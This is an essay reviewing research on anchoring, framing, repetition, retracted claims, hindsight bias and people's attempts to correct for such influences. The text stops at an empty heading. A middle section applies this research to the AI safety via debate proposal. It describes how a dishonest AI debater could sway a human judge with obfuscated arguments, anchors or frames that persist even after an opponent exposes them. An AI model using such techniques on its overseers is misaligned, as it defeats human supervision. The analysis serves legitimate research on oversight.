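# Persuasion that persists after it is pointed out: anchoring, framing, fluency and retracted claims

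## What it means for an influence to survive being pointed out

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied influences on judgement that can persist even after a person learns about and understands them. In 1994, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke called the general problem mental contamination, meaning an unwanted influence on a judgement from a process that the person does not observe or control. Much of the research has focused on five cases.

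An anchor is a number that pulls someone's estimate towards it when they see it beforehand. In the classic demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower, and then estimated that percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10, and 45 among those who saw 65.

A framing effect is a change in choice that comes from describing the same options differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the certain programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but 22% chose it when the same result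 was described as 400 people dying.

Repeating a statement can also make it seem more true. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, including false ones, and stayed flat for the rest. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

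The continued influence effect is the tendency to keep relying on a claim after it has been withdrawn. In a typical experiment, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They learn early on that flammable liquids in a closet caused it, and later that there were no such liquids. When asked afterwards what could have caused explosions during the fire, they still tend to mention the liquids. Johnson and Seifert, in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, also found that people used discredited information in their inferences.

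Hindsight bias, finally, is overestimating how foreseeable an outcome was once one knows it. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had just read that the British won put it at 57.2%, even though they were asked how likely the rest of the account made that outcome.

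Evidence can rebut a plain false claim. If a lawyer tells a jury that a shop was shut on the night of a theft, the opposing lawyer can produce a till receipt from nine o'clock that evening, and the jurors then have a better reason to reject the claim than they had to believe it. An opponent has nothing to rebut in the wheel of fortune, because nobody asserts anything about Africa by spinning it. Both descriptions of the disease programme are true, so an opponent cannot rebut those either. An opponent can show that a repeated statement is false, if it is, but repetition also increases belief in true statements, and that increase is not a claim anyone has made. The retracted claim is the odd case, because someone has refuted it and it still shapes the inferences of a reader who understands and remembers the refutation.

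### Noticing, accepting, adjusting and getting there

When people say that someone "saw through" an influence, they may mean that the person noticed it, accepted that it had worked on them, adjusted for it, or ended up with the judgement they would have reached without it. A person can do one of these without doing the next.

People often fail to notice an influence in the first place. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people facing a decision are normally unaware that it could be described another way, let alone that another description might change their choice. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) similarly attributes hindsight bias to people not realising how much seeing an event has changed their view of the world.

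People can also understand a warning about an influence but think it doesn't apply to them, in which case the warning changes nothing. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people who had rated themselves better than average read a description of how the tendency to do so could have affected their ratings, but insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective. In surveys, people also said they were less subject to various biases than the average American or their own classmates.

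People who accept that something has influenced them can overcorrect. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, 83 students first did a task that brought certain personality traits to mind. Then, in what looked like an unrelated study, they judged a person whose behaviour could be read favourably or unfavourably. Students judged the person in line with those traits unless the experimenters reminded them of the first task, in which case they judged the person in the opposite direction. The reminded students were probably correcting for an influence whose size they could not see. To correct themselves successfully, people need a fair idea of that size, among other things.

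The judgement a person would have reached without the influence is the hardest of the four to determine, because nobody can observe it in that person. Experimenters estimate it from a separate group who were not exposed to the influence. This works for anchors and known outcomes. For frames it is less clear that such a judgement exists, since any presentation of the disease problem has to describe it in some way. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people want their preferences not to depend on the frame, but are often unsure what to do when they find that they do. In the disease problem, it is not obvious which of the two preferences a person should give up.

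Correction can fail at many points, so it is not surprising that early experiments on warnings disagreed. In a 1994 survey quoted by Econlib (2010), Wilson and Brekke reported that awareness of an influence eliminated its effect in some studies, while in others people adjusted too little.

The kind of intervention also matters, and four terms distinguish the kinds. A forewarning comes before the influence ("you are about to see a random number"). A post-warning comes afterwards ("the number you saw was random"), when the influence may already have affected the person's judgment. A rebuttal is an argument against something the other side has said. A retraction withdraws an earlier claim as false or unsupported, and may also supply a better account.

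### How much is left

Most experiments on these interventions report whether an effect survived. It is more useful to know how much of it did. The remaining share is the effect left after a warning or correction, divided by the effect without it:

remaining share = (effect with the warning) ÷ (effect without the warning)

As an invented example, suppose people guess how many beans a jar holds after seeing either 100 or 900 on a card. Without a warning, those who saw 100 guess 300 on average and those who saw 900 guess 500, so the anchors produce a gap of 200 beans. Two more groups see the same cards but are first told that the numbers are random. They guess 340 and 470 on average, a gap of 130. The share of the gap that remains is 130 ÷ 200, or 0.65. A share of 1 would mean that the warning changed nothing, and a share of 0 that it closed the gap. A share above 1 would mean that the warning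 widened the gap, and a share below 0 that people overcorrected, as the reminded students did.

An average like this could mean that everyone reduced the anchor's pull by about a third, or that a third of the people escaped it while the rest ignored the warning. A share of 0 also doesn't prove that people made the guesses they would have made without an anchor. If both warned groups guess 350, the gap is gone, but a group that never saw a card might have guessed 400. The ratio is also unreliable when the unwarned effect is small, because a few unusual answers can then change it a lot.

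In the beans example, the warning removed about a third of the effect but did not eliminate it. A researcher can show that a warning failed to eliminate an effect by finding a gap between the warned groups. Showing that the warning did nothing takes far more data, because the researcher has to establish that this gap is the same, or nearly the same, as the gap between the unwarned groups.

Fischhoff found that learning an outcome raised its judged probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points across all his stories and endings. In a second experiment, he told students to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened", and the rise was 9.2 points, so about 0.85 of the effect remained. This ratio compares different sets of students. The instruction was also weaker than a full warning, because it asked students to set the outcome aside without telling them that outcomes distort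 judgement. Individual cases varied widely around the average. For the British victory, the rise under the instruction was only 0.4 points, and Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error.

Fischhoff reported the drop from 10.8 to 9.2 as "slightly but not significantly less". A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large, conventionally less than one time in twenty. A difference that falls short of significance may still be real, because the study may have had too few participants to detect it. If the plausible range for the share of the effect that remains after a warning runs from 0.6 to 1.1, for example, the data are consistent with a warning that removes two-fifths of the effect and with one that slightly increases it. A finding of "no significant reduction" therefore does not establish that warnings do not work.

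Studies in this literature often report changes in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A rise from 33.8% to 57.2% is 23.4 percentage points, or 69% in relative terms. When answers come in other units, researchers often report the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If d is 0.60 and the data are bell-shaped, the average member of the higher group stands above roughly 73% of the lower group.

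A replication repeats an earlier study with new participants. The open-science organisation FORRT keeps an atlas of replications, and its *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* page lists three for Fischhoff's paper. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 890 participants with the instruction to ignore the outcome, and found the bias at an average d of 0.60. FORRT counts the other two replications as failures. One of them was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting the data, which stopped them from choosing whichever analysis came out well. The other was counted as a failure because it found no significant difference, but that result alone can't show whether the bias was absent or the study was too small to detect it.

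### AI debate and what it assumes

All this bears on a proposal for supervising artificial intelligence. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses the problem that people may have to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for humans to assess, and proposes that a second system criticise the first. Two AI agents receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each agent for winning, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

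Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of objection and reply until it reaches something they can assess, rather than survey every destination. An agent can win by exposing one flaw in the other's case. The scheme depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

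They back the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. In the analogy, a checking procedure H replaces the human. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one agent may give H a proposed solution x, H can settle the problems in the class NP, where the test is whether H accepts some x. If an opponent may then reply, the test becomes whether there is an x that H still accepts after every possible reply y. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

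One of their examples shows that the method can find a lie because a lie about the whole always implies a lie about some part. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and Bob again says which part has a false count. After about thirty rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

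The 2018 paper's one completed experiment used the same logic with pictures. The judge, an image classifier, correctly identified handwritten digits from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, accuracy rose to 88.9%. But the judge was not a person and the debaters could not use words, so the result does not show how people cope with a skilful speaker.

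*AI safety via debate* allowed for judges who punish misleading behaviour once the other side reveals it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) restates the assumption in stricter form, describing a rule under which the judge automatically votes against a debater caught in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than truths, the best strategy under that rule is never to lie, but the rule does not apply to a debater who says nothing false.

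Irving and colleagues discussed belief bias, the tendency to rate arguments by whether one already agrees with the conclusion, and treated it as an open empirical question whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. They foresaw that a judge might keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown that another of the speaker's points was misleading. They suggested testing whether a longer debate reduces bias on a subject where people's unaided answers are prone to it. But their answer to outright manipulation of the judge was that the opponent "can win by pointing out the malicious attempt".

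Critics of debate have given more attention to a different weakness, obfuscated arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can build a case so tangled that the opponent cannot efficiently find the false step. With an anchor or a frame, the opponent may find the influence at once, name it correctly and convince the judge that it is there, and it may still sway the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) remark, in introducing their experiment on slanted debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

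If an opponent points out an influence that is not a claim, the judge might try to remove its effect from the verdict. Whether this works depends on how much of the effect remains. Or the judge might leave the verdict on the facts unchanged and penalise the debater who exerted the influence. The judge can do this without undoing the influence, but only if they agree that saying something true, or mentioning a number in passing, was an offence.

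## What a person needs in order to undo an unwanted influence

Wilson and Brekke (1994) proposed a model of how people remove an unwanted influence from a judgement. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) lists the model's conditions for success. The person has to know that a bias is at work, want to correct it, know which way and how far it has moved them, and be able to change their response by that amount.

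Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke (2002), in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented hiring decision. Ms Green, a partner in a law firm, interviews Mr Jones, a young African-American lawyer, and at once finds him arrogant and not brilliant enough. She argues against hiring him, but wonders whether his race affected her impression. She would have corrected nothing if the question had never occurred to her, if she had not cared about the answer, or if she had decided that her impression was accurate. If she accepts that his race counted against him, she still has to work out how much better she would otherwise have thought of him, without access to the process that formed her impression. Even if she works this out correctly, she might be able to change her vote but not how she feels about him.

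### How much error a correction leaves

Let b stand for the distance that an influence has moved someone's judgement, and b* for the distance the person believes it has moved them. If they correct by subtracting b*, this is what remains:

error left = b − b*

In an invented example, a teacher marks an essay by a student she likes. She would give it 60 out of 100 if she did not know who wrote it, but liking the student adds 8 marks, so her first impression is 68. The table shows the final mark she gives, depending on how large she thinks the bias is.

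| True bias (b) | Her estimate (b*) | Final mark | Error left (b − b*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 68 | 8 | No correction |
| 8 | 3 | 65 | 5 | Undercorrection |
| 8 | 8 | 60 | 0 | Accurate correction |
| 8 | 15 | 53 | −7 | Overcorrection |
| 8 | −4 | 72 | 12 | Correction in the wrong direction |
| 0 | 5 | 55 | −5 | Needless correction |

If the teacher is unaware of her bias, or does not mind it, she makes no correction. If she misjudges its size, she deducts too little or too much. She might even add marks when she should deduct them, because she believes she has been too hard on the student in trying to avoid favouritism. If her liking had no effect on the mark, any deduction creates an error. She may also lack the control to correct as much as she intends. She can take 8 marks off the essay, but she may find it harder to think less highly of it when she writes the student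 a reference.

Overcorrecting can be better than doing nothing. If the teacher deducts 15 marks, she is 7 marks out, compared with 8 if she deducts nothing. A correction improves the judgement if b* has the same sign as b and is less than twice its size, so here any deduction of less than 16 marks helps. A correction can more easily make a judgement worse when the bias is small. If the true bias were only 2 marks, any deduction above 4 would make the mark less accurate.

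In these terms, the remaining share is (b − b*) ÷ b, which is about 0.63 if the teacher deducts 3 marks and about −0.88 if she deducts 15.

An Econlib post quoting Wilson and Brekke's survey adds that economists would probably read a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection as a sign of rationality, presumably because people's estimates of the bias would then scatter around the true value and be right on average. That would be somewhat reassuring if the errors cancelled out within each kind of judgement. But the survey found the mixture across different studies, and someone who corrects too little for one influence and too much for another still gets both judgements wrong.

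### The bias blind spot

People who do not think they are biased set b* to zero. Psychologists have studied how people correct for an influence more closely than how they detect one. *Sources of Mental Contamination* (2000) proposes that detection depends on keeping track of where a thought came from, so people are more likely to miss an influence when its source resembles the source of what they are judging. On this view, a juror is more likely to confuse the evidence with something they read in a newspaper report of the trial than with the discomfort of their chair.

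The surveys by Pronin and colleagues also show how large this blind spot is. In one, 24 Stanford students rated how susceptible they and the average American were to eight biases, on a scale from 1 to 9. They rated themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Since Stanford students might really reason better than most Americans, the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, with average ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases when each was considered separately.

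The same 30 students said they were no less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking, or underestimating how long a task will take. People usually notice these failings in themselves, if only afterwards. Similarly, 76 travellers surveyed at San Francisco airport rated themselves as susceptible as other travellers to biases that people come to notice in themselves. For biases that people seldom notice, they rated themselves less susceptible than others by about half a point on a 9-point scale. The seldom-noticed biases also tended to be less flattering, so the survey could not fully separate failing to see a bias from not wanting to admit it.

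Their experiment with better-than-average ratings is closer to what happens when an opponent points out a bias. Of the 91 students, 79 rated themselves above the average Stanford student across six traits. After reading that 70–80% of people do this, only 19 of the 79 (24%) said that objective measures would be less flattering than their own ratings. The other 60 either stood by their ratings (63%) or thought they had been too modest (13%). Some of these 60 may well have been right, but it is unlikely that 60 out of 91 typical students were better than average.

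People see a bias more readily in someone else than in themselves. Pronin and colleagues gave 20 pairs of students a bogus test of social intelligence, then told one member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid than the student with the low score did. After reading about this self-serving tendency, the students in those pairs rated the influence of each score on a 7-point scale. They said that their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test (4.30) more than their own score had influenced theirs (3.57). Most of this difference came from students with high scores judging partners with low scores. Students with low scores saw about as much bias in themselves as in their partners.

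Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, traces the bias blind spot to two habits besides the wish to think well of oneself. People look inward for signs of bias, but bias often operates unconsciously, so they can miss it. They also assume that they see things as they are, and conclude that anyone who sees things differently must be biased. Someone whose bias is pointed out may therefore decide that the speaker is the biased one.

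*The Bias Blind Spot Across Childhood* describes the blind spot as common among adults and hard to overcome. The page *Bias blind spot* describes a questionnaire that Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues built to measure it. People rate how prone they and the average American are to 14 biases, and their score is the average American's rating minus their own, averaged across the biases. If a representative group of Americans has a clearly positive average score, some of its members must be wrong about themselves. One person's high score is weaker evidence of error, because that person might really be less biased than most.

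### Correcting by one's own theory

In the flexible correction model, which Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed in the 1990s, someone who suspects a bias gets b* from their naive theories, meaning their everyday beliefs about what sways their judgement and by how much. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) sets out the steps. People look for possible sources of bias. When they find one, they recall or form a theory of its direction and size, and adjust accordingly if they are willing and able to. These steps resemble Wilson and Brekke's conditions, but they describe what people do whether or not their theory is right. People correct for the bias they believe they have, even if the real one is larger, smaller or absent.

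People can also correct in either direction. An influence may pull a judgement towards itself, which psychologists call assimilation, or push it away, which they call contrast, as when a mild day feels cold after a week of heat. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty and Wegener (1993) observed that previous studies seemed to treat assimilation as the default and contrast as the result of correcting for it. In the flexible correction model, people who think an influence has pushed their judgement away will move it back towards that influence.

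An unpublished experiment from 1996, which Petty and colleagues describe, tested whether people's theories about a bias guide how they correct for it. In what looked like a separate study, participants first said how they thought noise affects listeners. They then listened to a persuasive message through static that made it hard to hear, and the researchers instructed all of them to correct for bias. The more they believed that noise turns people against a speaker, the more favourably they rated this one. Since there was no comparison group without the instruction, the experiment shows that corrections followed people's theories but not how accurate those corrections were.

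Trying harder to be accurate does not give people a theory of how something is influencing them. In another experiment that Petty and colleagues describe, students saw an advertisement during a programme that put them in either a pleasant or a neutral mood. The pleasant mood made them like the product more, even when they had good reason to think carefully about it. The careful thinkers had more favourable thoughts about the product when in a good mood.

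### Overcorrecting for a speaker

Petty and colleagues then applied the model to persuasion, in two experiments at Ohio State University. In the first, 120 students read an interview with a college official who used to work at the rival University of Michigan. In one version he praised Ohio State's students at Michigan's expense, and in the other he did the reverse. The students then read his speech in favour of compulsory exams for final-year students, which made either four strong arguments or four weak ones. Before giving their opinion of the exams, half of the students received a post-warning not to let factors such as their opinion of the speaker influence their ratings.

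The researchers scored support for the exams so that the average student scored about zero. Without the warning, support averaged 0.18 for the likeable speaker and −0.35 for the dislikeable one. With the warning, it averaged −0.07 and 0.23. The gap went from 0.53 in favour of the likeable speaker to 0.30 in favour of the dislikeable one, so the remaining share is about −0.57. The warning's effect on the gap was statistically significant, but the original gap was not significant at the usual threshold, and Petty and colleagues reported no separate test of the reversed one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the warning changed the speaker's influence than that the warning reversed it.

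Most of the movement came from students who had read the dislikeable speaker's speech. They may have thought that he had swayed them more than a likeable speaker would have, or they may have been keener to be fair to him. How much he had swayed them is unknown, because no group read the speech without the interview. The warning did not widen the difference between the effects of strong and weak arguments, which suggests that students adjusted for the speaker rather than thinking harder about his case. The warning came after they had read the speech, so an earlier one might have worked differently.

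The other experiment shows how close reading can make correction unnecessary. Petty and colleagues gave 56 students only the strong arguments. They told half of them that the exams might begin the following year, which gave these students a reason to read closely. They told the others that the exams were ten years away and had them memorise a seven-digit number as a distraction. Among students who received no warning, the distracted group's support averaged 12.14 when the speaker was likeable and 6.00 when he was dislikeable, on a scale from −16 to 16. The attentive group's support hardly differed, averaging 9.00 with the likeable speaker and 8.43 with the dislikeable one.

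The warning had a similar effect on both groups. With the groups combined, it raised support for the dislikeable speaker's proposal from 7.21 to 11.64 and lowered support for the likeable speaker's from 10.57 to 9.29, though the fall was not significant. The attentive students had almost no bias to remove, but they corrected anyway, which made the dislikeable speaker more persuasive than the likeable one. These averages are rough because each condition had only about seven students, and Petty and colleagues again reported no separate test of the reversal.

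Midway through the experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State, and the researchers analysed the later sessions separately. On an 11-point scale of how hard they had tried to ignore their feelings about the speaker, students tested before the game averaged 7.5 and those tested after it averaged 4.9. The warning had no effect on the later students' opinions of the exams. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the later students seem to have lacked motivation. They knew what might bias them and had been told to set it aside, but they may have felt that their dislike was justified.

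### Problems of measurement and compliance

A theory that can account for undercorrection, overcorrection and needless correction risks explaining any result. Researchers can avoid this by measuring people's naive theories before seeing their corrections, as they did in the noise experiment. But Petty and colleagues accept that people may be unable to report how they made a correction, or which of several theories they used. If a correction does not match someone's stated theory, a defender of the model can always suppose that the person used an unstated one. Asking people about a bias may also give them a theory they did not have. And a correction in the expected direction need not come from a naive theory at all. Chien, Hsiao and colleagues review other mechanisms psychologists have proposed in *Setting aside mood-biased thoughts and judgements*.

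Some apparent correction may also be compliance with the experimenter. In the experiment with 56 students, the warning was to "judge the issue on its merits only". A student could take that as a hint to be more generous to the unpleasant speaker, and rate his proposal higher without thinking any better of it. The students' own reports do not rule this out, because they may have said what they thought they should. Even those who received no warning said they had tried to ignore their feelings about the speaker, at 6.9 on the 11-point scale, compared with 8.2 for those who were warned.

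Compliance alone does not easily explain the noise experiment, where everyone had the same instruction but their ratings varied with beliefs they had stated earlier. A better test would be to ask for people's opinions again weeks later, in a setting they do not connect with the experiment. The correction should still appear if their opinions really changed, but probably not if they gave their ratings to please the experimenter. Whether an opinion really changed matters less where only the response counts, as when a juror votes fairly because the judge asked them to.

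### What another person can supply by speaking

Wilson and Brekke's conditions apply to the person making the judgement, but they also suggest how much someone else can help by pointing out an influence. None of these experiments was designed to test this inference from the model.

Awareness is easy to supply because a speaker can simply name the influence, although the blind spot may stop the listener from accepting it. Direction is usually just as easy to supply, since a speaker can say that a high number will have pulled an estimate up, or that a friendly manner will have made a proposal look better. Speakers can also appeal to the listener's wish to be fair, but the students who took part after the football defeat show how such an appeal can fail.

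Wilson and colleagues, whose 1996 experiments tested the model's predictions with anchors, note that people who knew the wheel of fortune had influenced them would still not know how far to adjust. The speaker can rarely tell them. Even an experimenter with a comparison group learns only the average shift, and an ordinary argument has no comparison group. An opponent also has a reason to exaggerate the bias, because a listener who accepts too high a value for b* will overcorrect in the opponent's favour. Judges who tell jurors to disregard something lack that motive but face the same difficulty. Wegener, Kerr and colleagues applied the flexible correction model to such instructions in *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (2000).

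Control is the hardest condition to supply by speaking. A listener can change a number or a vote when asked, but cannot make a familiar statement feel new or forget how a war ended. Petty and colleagues suggest that a correction may become more automatic with practice, which would favour training programmes over a single warning.

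## Anchoring by random numbers despite warnings and rewards

In their 1974 wheel of fortune study, Tversky and Kahneman spun the wheel in front of the participants, who could see that the number had nothing to do with the United Nations. But they also told participants to compare the number with the answer, and then to estimate the answer by moving up or down from the number.

People may have given the number weight because these instructions made them think they were supposed to. Wilson and colleagues tested whether an uninformative number would still have an effect if nobody asked people to consider it as an answer. In their first experiment, some of the 116 students drew a slip from a bag that supposedly held a large range of numbers, but the number on their slips was always 1,930. They compared 1,930 with either the number of countries in the United Nations or the number of physicians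 in the local phone book. They then estimated the number of countries, which was 159 at the time.

Both comparisons raised the estimates, so the number had an effect even when students had compared it with something else. But it affected only students who knew little about the question. Those who knew more gave fairly accurate answers with or without the number, presumably because they roughly remembered the answer. The experiments on prizes and warnings therefore used a question that hardly anyone could answer, the number of physicians in the phone book, and left out the few students who claimed to know, so the results are about people who were more or less guessing.

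### Offering a prize

The experiment on prizes used 58 students from a social psychology class. Half of them received an identification number close to 1,930 on a sticky note and said whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians. The experimenters promised dinner for two to whoever gave the most accurate answer to one question. For some students this was the question about physicians. For the others it was a later question about how many varieties of rice the world grows, so they had no special reason to answer the physician question accurately.

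Students who had seen a number gave much higher estimates, and the prize made no detectable difference to this gap. The prize did raise estimates on the physicians question, whether or not students had seen a number. Wilson and colleagues suggest that students competing for it thought harder and decided that their first guess was too low.

This experiment is weak evidence that rewards do nothing. Only 22 students in the analysis had seen a number, so the comparison was between two groups of about 11. The researchers eventually paid a $50 prize to one of roughly 70 participants, so the reward was worth less than a dollar each on average. The experiment does show that wanting to be right is not enough to remove a large anchoring effect, as the model of mental contamination predicts for people who don't know how far the number has moved their answers.

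### Seven warnings

In the experiment on warnings, 408 students estimated the number of physicians. One group saw no identification number. A second group copied one down and compared it with the number of physicians, but read no warning. Seven more groups did the same and also read a warning that a number in someone's head can influence their answers to later questions, along with a request not to let this happen.

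One of the seven warnings did not mention the direction of the effect, and one wrongly said that large numbers make people answer too low. The other five correctly said that large numbers push answers up. Four of these also named the identification number as a likely influence. Those four came at different times: before students saw the number, after they had copied it, after they had compared it with the number of physicians, or after they had given an estimate, which they could then revise.

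Every group that saw a number gave significantly higher estimates than the group that saw none, and the groups that saw a number did not differ significantly from each other. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the warnings had failed, "regardless of their form or placement". They meant that no warning eliminated the effect, but the averages suggest that some warnings reduced it considerably.

| Group | Average estimate | Excess over 219 | Remaining share |
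|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 219 | – | – |
| Number, before any warning | 745 | 526 | 1.00 |
| Warned in advance, wrong direction | 641 | 422 | 0.80 |
| Warned in advance, right direction | 487 | 268 | 0.51 |
| Same, naming the identification number | 539 | 320 | 0.61 |
| Same, but after copying the number | 501 | 282 | 0.54 |

The 745 is the average first estimate of the students who answered before reading their warning. Relative to that average, between 51% and 61% of the anchoring effect remained despite a correct warning.

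This is a rough figure, partly because a few very high answers pulled up the averages. The researchers reduced the influence of those answers in their tests by using the logarithms of the estimates, but the averages in the table come from the raw numbers. Measuring the effect as a multiple of 219 instead of a difference from it, and comparing the logarithms of those multiples, raises the remaining share to between 0.65 and 0.74. The calculation also compares different students, with only about 45 in each group, so the result can be noisy. For example, in the group with the wrong warning, students who believed that large numbers had lowered their answers should have adjusted upwards and averaged above 745, but they averaged 641.

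Two other comparisons give better evidence that the warnings had an effect. In a comparison within the same people, students who had already answered lowered their estimates significantly when they read the warning. The wrong-direction group's estimates were also significantly higher than those of the three correctly warned groups in the table. Students seem to have corrected in whichever direction the warning suggested, as the flexible correction model would predict, but by too little. They may also have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Wilson and colleagues think this unlikely because the answers were anonymous, but students can want to follow instructions even when nobody can identify them.

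### What people thought the number had done

After giving their estimates, students rated how much the number had influenced them and how much it had influenced others, on a scale where 5 meant no effect and higher ratings meant that it had raised the estimate. The average ratings were 5.23 for themselves and 5.53 for others. Both are close to no effect, although the number had more than doubled the typical group's estimate.

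The warnings changed only the ratings of influence on others. Students who read a late warning rated this influence at about 6, compared with 4.92 for those who read that numbers lower people's answers. Students rated their own susceptibility about the same whichever warning they had read. As in the bias blind spot studies, they accepted that people in general are influenced but exempted themselves.

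People who said the number had no effect on them still gave an average estimate of 365, compared with 219 in the group that saw no number. Taken at face value, they were wrong about themselves but less affected than the others. However, people may have judged the number's influence from their own estimates, assuming that it must have raised a high one. In that case, the group that reported no influence would include disproportionately many people whose estimates were low for other reasons, and 365 would understate how much the number affected them.

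The results differ from those of the students who overcorrected when reminded of an earlier task about personality traits. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people have different naive theories about the two influences. People find it plausible that thinking about recklessness could affect their view of a stranger, so they correct for it, sometimes too much. They find it absurd that an identification number could affect their estimate of how many doctors are in town, so they hardly correct at all.

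### How a number might move an estimate

Psychologists disagree about how anchors work, and the main accounts give different reasons why a warning might fail.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor, notice that it is wrong, and move away from it but stop too soon. In Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich's version, people stop at the first value that seems plausible, which is the edge of the plausible range nearest the anchor. Someone who considers anything from 200 to 700 physicians plausible will stop at around 700 if they start at 1,930, and at around 200 if they start at 50. If this explanation is right, a warning or a reward should reduce anchoring, provided that it makes people keep adjusting past that edge.

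According to the selective accessibility model, when people consider whether an anchor could be the right answer, they look for reasons why it might be. If the anchor is 1,930 physicians, for example, they might think of the large hospital on the edge of town. Those reasons are then easier to recall when they make their own estimate. A general warning would do little, because even careful reasoning would start from a one-sided set of facts. It would help more to look for reasons why the anchor is wrong, a technique known as considering the opposite.

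Numeric priming is the simpler idea that a number someone has just seen is still active in memory, so it comes to mind as a possible answer to the next question, whatever it is. A warning might help people recognise where the number came from and dismiss it. It might also strengthen the effect, because it draws attention to the number. In another of Wilson and colleagues' experiments, the anchor had more effect the more closely students had to attend to it.

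According to the scale distortion account, an anchor changes the numbers people use to express a belief but not the belief itself. After someone has thought about 1,930, a figure like 400 seems small, so a person who believes there are "a fair number" of physicians will choose a higher figure. On this account, thinking harder about physicians would not reduce the anchor's effect, but answering in some other form might.

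A more recent proposal is that anchoring occurs because people avoid adjustments that look extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) tested this by varying how extreme a given adjustment seemed. It used the last digit of participants' phone numbers so that they could see the variation was random. If the proposal is right, telling people to adjust more would help only if it made a large adjustment seem normal.

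### Starting points that people choose themselves

In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), Epley and Gilovich proposed that two of these mechanisms operate in different situations. When people are asked at what temperature vodka freezes, many start from the freezing point of water, which they know is too high, and work downwards. Adjusting from this self-generated anchor takes effort. When people are asked whether the telephone was invented before or after 1920, and then in what year, the question provides the anchor, and selective accessibility operates instead. Warnings and rewards should therefore help with the first kind of question but not the second. Two experiments found this pattern, which offered an explanation of why neither intervention had worked in earlier studies, where researchers had mostly provided the anchors.

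The finding about warnings has not held up well. The original experiment tested 48 people recruited at a train station near Boston. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated it with the same questions on 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents. Their warning described an estate agent who thinks first of the last house she valued, and asked people not to anchor too much on the first information that came to mind. The warning slightly increased adjustment from self-generated anchors in one sample, made no difference in another and reduced adjustment in the third. It had no significant effect with provided anchors.

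Two further attempts had similar results. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues ran three replications with 657 participants in total, reported in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (2024). They found anchoring with both kinds of anchor, and no evidence that warnings changed the effect of either. FORRT's replication record for Epley and Gilovich's 2006 paper, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, also lists a failed 2021 replication by Kroworsch and colleagues, who reported evidence against the idea that warnings increase adjustment from self-generated anchors.

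These warnings were vaguer than the best ones in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, so the results don't show that warnings fail with every kind of anchor. The estate agent's story explains that first impressions can make an estimate too high or too low, which leaves people to work out the direction. They can probably do so for the vodka question, but they may not know whether the answer to the telephone question is before or after 1920.

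*The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* argues that this uncertainty about direction has misled researchers. According to the paper, people do adjust from numbers someone else provides, but when they are unsure which way to adjust, trying harder can move their estimates back towards the anchor as well as away from it. The average distance from the anchor would then hide the adjustment. If so, self-generated and provided anchors differ mainly in whether people know which way to adjust, and adjustment and selective accessibility could both affect the same estimate.

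### Giving people more time

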